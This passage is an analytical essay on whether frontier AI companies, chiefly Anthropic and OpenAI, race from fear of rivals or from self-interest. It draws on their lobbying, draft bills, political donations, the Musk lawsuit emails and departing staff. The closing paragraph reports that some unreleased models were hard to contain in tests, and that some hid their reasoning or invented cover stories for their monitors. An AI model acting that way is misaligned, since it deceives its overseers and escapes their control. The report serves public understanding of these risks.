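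Anthropic has described its arrangements in more detail. Before each model's release, its Frontier Red Team tests the model for abilities that would help hackers, and the company may delay or withhold it because of the results. But *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the chief executive and another officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessments and resulting plans are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve only decisions that rely heavily on the race argument. The trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of a class of votes for a year.

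Sharma suggests that a company's finance chief should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves any launch. For Anthropic, that cost would be about $22 billion if its $895 billion in commitments fell due evenly over ten years. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and it could keep selling its existing models during the delay. Anthropic can therefore probably afford such a pause, and whether it takes one depends mostly on what Amodei and his co-founders want.

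## Lobbying and political spending

A company that races only because its rivals do (a prisoner's dilemma) should want a rule that binds everyone, while one that would rather race regardless (deadlock) should oppose it. Lobbying is therefore better evidence of a company's motives than its releases or budgets, when outsiders can see it. But most lobbying happens in private meetings, and companies choose which of their letters to publish.

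### Who supported which rules

The European Union's AI Act was the first broad AI law. In 2022, while the Act was still being planned, OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as inherently high-risk, *TIME* later reported. The final Act mostly did not classify such systems as high-risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

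In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. It would also have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Musk supported it, although xAI was building models large enough to be covered.

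Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill.

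Amodei gave a fuller account in a long December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) printed in Chinese translation. He says he worked on the bill for hours a day over several weeks and wrote several alternative versions himself. He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company became neutral. He thinks the other companies came close to neutrality but found even the amended bill too strict. He also says one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill completely.

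This explains why a company that wanted a law might ask for a weaker bill. But a company protecting itself might have asked for the same amendments, since they reduced Anthropic's legal exposure and did not win over the large companies. Amodei's letter and a later phone call to Newsom are harder to explain as self-protection, because a company that wanted only protection could have kept quiet after getting its amendments.

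SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it and argued that without such a law companies might put growth ahead of safety and transparency, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Meta lobbied against the bill too, though a spokesman later called it a step in the right direction.

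Some safety advocates accuse Anthropic of settling for a weak law. Amodei replies that the company had drafted a stronger version, and that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large developer neutral. He says the law's passage then allowed Anthropic to push stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is less straightforward. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only the largest developers. A year later Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. Between the two statements, Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill rewritten to resemble SB 53, so Anthropic may have objected to one version and supported the other.

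In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. Semafor reported that he wanted a national disclosure standard instead. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

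Opponents of state rules had a serious argument. *Reason* quotes a critic who thought 50 state transparency laws would be a burden and could even make AI models harder to understand. A developer could sincerely want strict regulation without wanting 50 versions of it.

One national law would meet that objection. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption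 of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had motivated her to support a bill, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group.

Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. By December, Trahan had revised it so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

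| Company | Supported | Opposed or tried to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 1047 once amended; SB 53; the final RAISE Act; Illinois and Massachusetts audit bills; the EU code | SB 1047 as first written; the ten-year ban on state laws |
| OpenAI | The EU code; federal audits and a stronger SB 53, both in 2026 | Parts of the EU AI Act; SB 1047; SB 53 in 2025; the Massachusetts audit bill |
| Google | The EU code; federal override of state AI laws | SB 1047 |
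| Meta | The ten-year ban on state laws | SB 1047; SB 53 at first; the EU code |
| xAI | SB 1047, through Musk; the safety chapter of the EU code | The rest of the EU code |

OpenAI said it opposed the two California bills because safety rules should be federal. If that was the real reason, it should have asked the federal government for strong rules. Altman did so in May 2023, when he urged senators to create a licensing agency. But in March 2025, between its letters against SB 1047 and SB 53, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary arrangement. Two months later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI mainly objected to binding rules, whether state or federal.

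OpenAI's support for federal audits in 2026 is evidence to the contrary, but it came after the Hugging Face attack, when regulation had become much more likely and the company had good reason to help write the rules. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is stronger evidence because it came when the White House was hostile to state regulation and most of the industry opposed the bill. Amodei says that parts of the government have been hostile to Anthropic partly because of this work.

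### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for because of China

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan. Both companies replied in March and cited competition with China, but their requests overlapped less than one might expect from that shared argument.

OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal experts. It asked for a legal right to train on copyrighted material, and argued that America would effectively lose the race if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones couldn't. It also proposed keeping advanced chips from China, promoting American AI to friendly countries, and building more data centers and power infrastructure.

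Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, including on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the existing limits. It also asked for more money for the agency that enforces the controls, closer cooperation between AI companies and intelligence agencies to prevent theft, and government testing of AI models for national security risks. Like OpenAI, it asked for a great deal of electricity, 50 gigawatts by 2027. It did not bring up copyright or ask for an override of state law.

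If China had no AI industry, chip controls would be pointless, and protection against theft would be less urgent but still useful. A right to train on copyrighted books and relief from state laws would be worth almost exactly as much to OpenAI as they are now, which suggests that competition with China was more an argument for those two requests than the reason OpenAI made them.

OpenAI could answer that a request can help both the company and the country. American developers would fall behind if they lost access to most text and images. But a developer concerned only about China could have accepted a rule that guaranteed developers access to copyrighted work and required them to pay for it. Overriding state laws would matter to the race only if those laws caused long delays, and SB 53 would not, because it mostly requires publishing documents.

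Anthropic's requests follow more directly from the fear of a rival state, although chip controls also weaken its Chinese competitors. In September 2025 the company stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia, which strongly opposes the controls, agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but Amodei attacked chip sales to China again at Davos two months later.

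Amodei has continued to press for export controls. In June 2026 he backed two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step toward tightening controls on chips and the machines that make them. In November he again called for "holding the line on export controls", this time alongside talks with China about safety.

OpenAI, by contrast, has moved away from supporting export controls. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct was that they don't work, and Mowshowitz remarked in October 2026 that OpenAI had stopped supporting them. Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons, since Chinese companies have kept producing strong models despite the controls. But OpenAI cited China to win copyright exemptions and relief from state laws, then gave up the one request that mainly hurt China, so it is not behaving as if China were its chief worry.

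In its March 2025 submission, Google also asked for copyright exceptions and federal override of state laws. Google, which runs one of the largest clouds, complained that export rules disproportionately burdened American cloud companies. Meta and xAI have said much less about chips in public.

### Money for lobbyists and elections

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 in 2024. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, but that total also covers lobbying on child safety, privacy and competition law, so it isn't a measure of Meta's spending on AI policy. The totals also don't show what the companies lobbied for, since OpenAI and Anthropic spent nearly the same amount in a year when they disagreed about most of the AI bills.

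Election spending has been much larger, and it is easier to tell which policies it supports. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that favors one national AI policy over state rules, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife, Anna, gave $25 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

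Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was putting $65 million into them, with separate groups for Republicans, Democrats and California. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Its leaders, former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million. Amodei says Anthropic gave the money partly to counter Leading the Future.

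After the November elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the safety groups well, though AI did not seem to have decided many races.

Brockman gave the money as an individual, and OpenAI said in February that it would not fund such groups, so his gift is weaker evidence about the company than a corporate donation would be. But he helps run OpenAI, and if he objected to having 50 different state laws, he could have supported a campaign for a strict national one. Instead he funded a campaign against the author of a New York law that binds every frontier developer selling in the state, one of the few state laws of its kind.

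None of these sums is large for the companies. Anthropic's $20 million gift was more than six times what it spent on lobbying in 2025, but at its third-quarter rate of revenue, the company takes in that much in about three hours. The political consequences were more serious, since the gift set the company against donors close to an administration that was already hostile to it. But the gift may also have helped Anthropic recruit staff who wanted to work for a safety-minded company, so even this is imperfect evidence of sincerity.

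### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the company's response: "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." The text was 37 pages long and unfinished, with blanks for some of the penalties, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. These were its main provisions:

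- It covered developers that had used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold, and used a $500 million revenue test to set a second tier of duties.
- Outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators had to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
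- Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which could suspend it for an initial 45 days.
- The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- States could no longer make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting or outside evaluation, but would keep their laws on matters such as child safety and privacy.

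Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the most detailed attack, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, with no license and no federal standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

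The loudest objection was about state law. Anthropic's draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which the company had supported. The FRONTIER Act would have overridden them too, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have had no power to write or update standards, so only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter, even though Anthropic expected AI to change dramatically within a year or two.

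Hashim concedes that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had better rules on security inside AI companies, and it dealt with models that escape containment and with AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics a few days later. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. He said that federal policymakers had asked Anthropic to put its June policy framework into legislative language, that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that the danger thresholds came from California law. He argued that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse, and that Congress was unlikely to pass a law that left the states completely free. But he promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states could still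 set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied. He thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some disasters can't be undone. Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's other national security powers in place, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. In June a Commerce directive had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, so the company had a reasonable fear of arbitrary government power as well as a commercial interest in limiting that power.

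In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the section overriding state law was too broad. He said he had not read the draft, which he described as a quick, practical exercise and not a serious effort to get a bill passed. For a serious effort, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to lawmakers in Washington. He now says that federal rules should serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed.

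He still defends the role of the courts, arguing that an agency that can block any model for any reason never has to develop a rigorous procedure and may end up more lenient than one that must justify its decisions to a judge. This is a reasonable argument about agencies in general, but it doesn't explain why the court should have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale.

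Amodei's account is also hard to reconcile with what the company said in October. A spokesperson said then that Congress should act on these policies, but Amodei now says the text was not even a first draft of what AI safety law should look like. He insists that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public. Yet his June essay called for either a government agency or private evaluators that the government would authorize and inspect against set standards, while the draft let the evaluators certify themselves.

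Amodei is less likely to have deliberately deceived anyone, since he hadn't read the text. But that makes the draft better evidence about the rest of the company, because it shows what Anthropic's policy staff and lawyers were willing to ask for without his close attention. If they had just been careless, some of the mistakes should have hurt Anthropic. Most of the mistakes critics found helped it, by weakening the evaluators, making models harder to block and removing the states' role. The low computing threshold and the security rules are exceptions, so this is moderate evidence that commercial interests shaped the draft, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's public support for regulation is insincere.

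### Whom the rules would burden

*Regulatory capture* happens when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Fortune (2024) described a common fear that AI rules would protect OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta from competition, and said many people were suspicious when Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023. Amodei complains that Anthropic is also accused of seeking regulatory capture when it supports regulation. In his December post, he says he read economic theory on the subject while working on SB 1047 and concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense.

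He has an obvious interest in that conclusion. A better way to judge the charge is to ask who would pay for each rule.

| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | Would a leader that cared only about profit want it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of the most expensive models | No |
| SB 53 | Large developers that did not already publish their safety procedures | Perhaps |
| Ban on state AI laws | People the state laws would have protected | Yes |
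| Chip export controls | Chinese developers and Nvidia | Yes, unless it depended on Nvidia's goodwill |
| Right to train on copyrighted work | Authors and publishers | Yes |
| Audits in Anthropic's leaked draft | The smaller frontier developers, relative to their income | Perhaps |
| Power to block a model quickly | Developers with the most capable models | No |

SB 1047 is a bad example of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought the bill, which they should have welcomed if it had protected them from competition. They would have faced the greatest legal exposure, while a start-up that spent less than $100 million on a model would have been exempt. The bill would also have applied to Anthropic, which gave it late and qualified support.

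The charge has more force against SB 53. Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so it had little new work to do, whereas a competitor with no safety documents had to start producing them. According to Semafor, an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the law punishes missing paperwork rather than actual harm. Such a rule suits companies that have already done the paperwork. But the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law does little to keep start-ups out. It raises compliance costs mainly for large rivals that had been less open, which a company pursuing a race to the top would also want. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore consistent with either motive, and the only evidence here that helps distinguish them is that Anthropic had to defy the White House to support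 the law.

Regular audits like those in Anthropic's leaked draft would burden smaller frontier developers more than larger ones. If each evaluation cost $5 million, two a year would take 2 percent of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million annually, but only about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Audits could still be a good idea, since a smaller company can also build a dangerous model, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives up much by endorsing them.

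A power to block models would hurt the leading developers most. If a court imposed a 45-day suspension on a model that brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose roughly $4 billion in sales, minus whatever customers spent on its older models instead. Such a power is therefore the best test of whether a leading developer will accept a rule that hurts it. Anthropic was the first large developer to propose such a power, which it did voluntarily in June 2026, but the text it then showed to Congress made the power very hard to use.

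## What founders and staff said in private, under oath or on leaving

Executives write speeches and policy submissions to win people over. They are under less pressure to do that in private messages, and a message's date can show whether a reason came before the decision it supports. But colleagues also try to persuade each other, and some of them are donors. People also write some messages in anger. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked memo attacking Altman, saying he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Other discussions never get written down. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he was happy to discuss OpenAI's fundraising and hardware, but preferred not to do so by email.

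Most of the early record comes from the lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so lawyers on both sides chose much of what the public has seen. In one filing, Musk's side quoted him as insisting in September 2017 that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the conversation, in which Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI was selective too. It responded to several excerpts from Brockman's private notes but not, as the technology site 3DTested pointed out, to the one in which he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion.

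### Fear of Google

The earliest race argument in the record is Altman's email to Musk of May 25, 2015, about building AI before Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages, shows that Altman also asked in that email whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should launch a Manhattan Project for AI. A nonprofit would hold the technology, and staff would receive "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December.

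The argument therefore came almost seven months before the decision. But the only reason Altman gave for believing that nobody could stop AI was that he had thought about it a lot. His email contained both an argument and a plan, so we can't tell from it which he thought of first. He was also writing to a very rich potential donor. By February 2016 Musk was telling colleagues that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If Altman already knew about this fear, he picked the argument most likely to persuade Musk.

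The founders mostly kept their fear of Google private. Musk's draft opening for the launch announcement described a nonprofit with no duty to make money, which would keep AI from being too concentrated. Neither it nor Altman's revision mentioned Google. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and to talk about humanity winning. On launch day, however, Musk told the staff that organizations they knew well outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin". People usually give their excuses in public, so the founders' fear was probably real, although they also had a reason to keep quiet about it because they were trying to recruit Google's researchers.

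OpenAI's public commitment to openness was partly a recruiting device. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to the other founders that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", but that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI got closer. Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* conceding that giving away all the research might not be best in the long run.

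Fear of DeepMind also led OpenAI to spend more on pay. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. When Brockman asked in February whether to hold firm on pay for new recruits, Musk, who was one of the people funding OpenAI, told him to go higher, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

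That month Musk also told his colleagues that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This may be good advice for a start-up, but it is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a leader that overestimates how close its rival is will take less care than its lead allows. Brockman, too, could assume the worst about competitors. In 2018 he described the Partnership on AI, an industry group, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

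### Money and control

In the surviving messages from the summer of 2017, the founders raised the need to keep up with Google's computing power before they discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. On July 12 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI might eventually take up to $10 billion of hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs. The next day, Brockman reported that he and Musk had talked about whether a nonprofit was still the right structure.

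On July 21 Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's AI ambitions and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He added, "Maybe another reason to change course," and Brockman agreed completely. They had been discussing the change for at least eight days, so concern about China can't have prompted it. The risk of theft was also a strange reason to become a for-profit company, which is no harder to steal from than a nonprofit, although Brockman hoped that OpenAI would later become a government project. The exchange does show that OpenAI's founders were using the China argument in private within two years of starting the company, long before any Chinese company had caught up with the American ones.

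The founders' estimates suggest that the race didn't require a new structure right away. Sutskever expected the extra GPUs to cost at most $18 million over the following year. In September, Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions in donations. In November, Brockman estimated the 2018 budget at no more than $150 million and wrote that more money wouldn't make them move faster for now. By these figures, donations could have covered the 2018 budget, but probably not the $10 billion they expected to need eventually. So although competition with Google explains why they wanted investors at some point, it doesn't explain why they were already negotiating over shares.

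Much of the negotiation was about Musk's power. He wanted more than half the equity, according to Brockman, and initial control, which he said would "change quickly" as the board grew. OpenAI says he also talked about needing $80 billion for a city on Mars, though it published this while he was suing it. On September 20 Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that they were all afraid Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

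The two men were just as blunt with Altman, telling him that they couldn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him and that "your stated reasons have changed". They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they hadn't pushed harder on the question of control because they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years drive their decisions.

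Few documents come closer than this email to showing rationalization from the inside. Two people who cared about the mission realized only at the end of a long negotiation that money had been influencing them. But the email was part of that negotiation, and they may have admitted the fault to get others to give ground. Musk gave none and broke off the talks nine minutes later. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In March 2019 he became chief executive of OpenAI's new for-profit arm, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money.

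Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message that he personally had no equity, so control explains his part in this better than money does. He had asked Zilis to read a draft of the message, so it may have been carefully prepared even though it was private.

On January 31, 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for him at Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use Tesla's profits to fund its work, and Musk agreed that this was the only path with any hope. Brockman also thought OpenAI had to change, but he wanted to expand OpenAI itself. All three were worried about Google, and each recommended building up the organization he worked for. Their worry may well have been justified, but their own positions seem to have decided what they proposed to do about it.

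In his reply to Musk that night, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Two months later Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, with its promise to stop competing with a safer project. Brockman's message is good evidence that at least one founder meant that promise when OpenAI made it. But he made the point under the heading "Moral high ground" and called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool, so he also knew the position was useful.

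### Brockman's notes and the verdict

Brockman apparently wrote his notes for himself, and they are the most candid documents in the case. On November 6, 2017, he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a b-corp, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that they wanted Musk out, and that converting the nonprofit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In another entry he complained that Musk's terms would ruin their ability to choose and "the economics".

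OpenAI replies that Brockman and Sutskever never made the commitment Musk demanded, because they thought it would be deceptive to make it and then change the structure. The longer extracts make this plausible. They also show that the two men preferred the nonprofit to a merger with Tesla.

Google barely appears in these extracts, and Brockman worried instead about Musk as a competitor. But the lawyers were arguing about how OpenAI had treated Musk and had little use for passages about DeepMind, so Brockman may have been thinking about Google just as much as before. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, it cited the cost of computing power and staff. Sutskever had given much the same reason in private in July 2017, so it was a real one. The announcement left out the founders' interest in their own shares and their fight with Musk over control.

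The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Brockman testified that Musk, on leaving OpenAI, said he would build AGI inside Tesla and that the most important thing was to have a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Musk allegedly added that the work would be secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", according to *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026). Brockman was Musk's opponent, recalling a conversation from eight years earlier. He had little to gain by making Musk's fear of Google sound sincere, so that part is fairly credible, but he had more reason to mention the secrecy.

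The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls Brockman's November entry the most damaging evidence against OpenAI, and the judge had cited it when she allowed the trial. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither she nor the jury therefore had to decide what the entry meant or whether OpenAI's founders were honest about their reasons. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

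### What Anthropic told investors and staff

Much less of Anthropic's early correspondence is public, but Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* summarizes a document the company prepared for investors, which TechCrunch obtained in 2023. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It also reportedly told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

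In *Core views on AI safety*, published the same year, Anthropic said that it needed large models for safety research and that it worried about speeding up the field. The two documents are compatible, because if a company that fell behind could never catch up, a safety-minded developer would have to stay near the front to keep access to the best models. But the prospect of a permanent lead also gives every developer a reason to go faster, and Anthropic was using it to attract investors. Because the investor document was meant to raise money, it is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders believed the forecast and stronger evidence that they were willing to use it.

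Some people heard a different message. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build models at the frontier but release only second-best ones. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic tailored its message to win support, telling safety-minded listeners about restraint and investors about an unbeatable lead. But ChatGPT came out a month after Gwern's conversation, and Anthropic could sincerely have changed its plans once the race it had hoped to avoid was under way. Moskovitz and Gwern may also have remembered a loose statement of intent as a promise.

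In July 2025 *WIRED* obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. His main reason was that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without the Gulf's money. He admitted that the investment would enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", but wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the message with his earlier public argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

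Two of Amodei's reasons for racing conflicted here, and the need to stay at the frontier mostly outweighed the fear of helping autocracies. He planned to take the money without agreeing to other demands, but he acknowledged that hoping for more later could give those governments some influence. By Jervis's standard, this is better reasoning than a memo in which every consideration favours the deal. But Amodei was defending the plan to employees he needed to keep, and he expected accusations of hypocrisy. It is also unclear from the message whether the race argument led him to seek Gulf money or he wanted the money first.

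A copyright lawsuit has also made some of Meta's messages public. In October 2023 the head of its generative AI group told a colleague that their goal had to be GPT-4, and that Meta needed to learn to build frontier models and win the race. Other employees argued for training on LibGen, a library of pirated books, partly because they thought Meta needed it to match the best models' test scores. The rivals in these messages were other companies, as they were in the internal Google presentation of early 2023, after ChatGPT's release. For xAI, the closest public equivalent is Musk's correspondence from his years at OpenAI.

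### Resigning and staying

Departing employees can speak more freely than executives, but they may also have grievances or new employers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had less to gain than most. He left after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives, even though he still owned OpenAI shares. Giving up his Anthropic shares is evidence that he was sincere, though outsiders can't tell how much they were worth.

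Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Jan Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI, by contrast, was about things that had already happened to his team. Coxon also told Axios that there was sometimes, maybe, an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

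This is unusually direct evidence of how people at Anthropic talk about the race. If Coxon is right, his colleagues do believe in the threat from rivals, so the race argument isn't just something the company tells outsiders. But they may exaggerate the threat in a way that suits what they are already doing, as Musk recommended in 2016. Coxon hedged the remark, however, and in four months he can't have seen many of the company's big decisions.

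He also wrote that executives and senior researchers sound calmer about the danger in public than in private, CTech reported. In his view, many people at OpenAI don't really grasp what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but are locked in a race. If he is right, Anthropic's staff are acting like players in a prisoner's dilemma, and teaching a developer more about the danger won't necessarily slow it down.

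Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Curi and colleagues reported that he also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, though they held similar beliefs about the risk, much as Rotblat and Szilard had responded differently to the bomb. If a researcher's beliefs about the danger can't predict what that researcher will do, they are an even poorer guide to what the company will do, because other people make its decisions.

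Mrinank Sharma's reasons for leaving Anthropic were less clear. Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned on February 9, 2026, two weeks before the company dropped its promise to pause. Many commentators suspected that Anthropic had compromised on safety, but Sharma's letter warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*.

Many employees who have stayed are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been hard to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were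 fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

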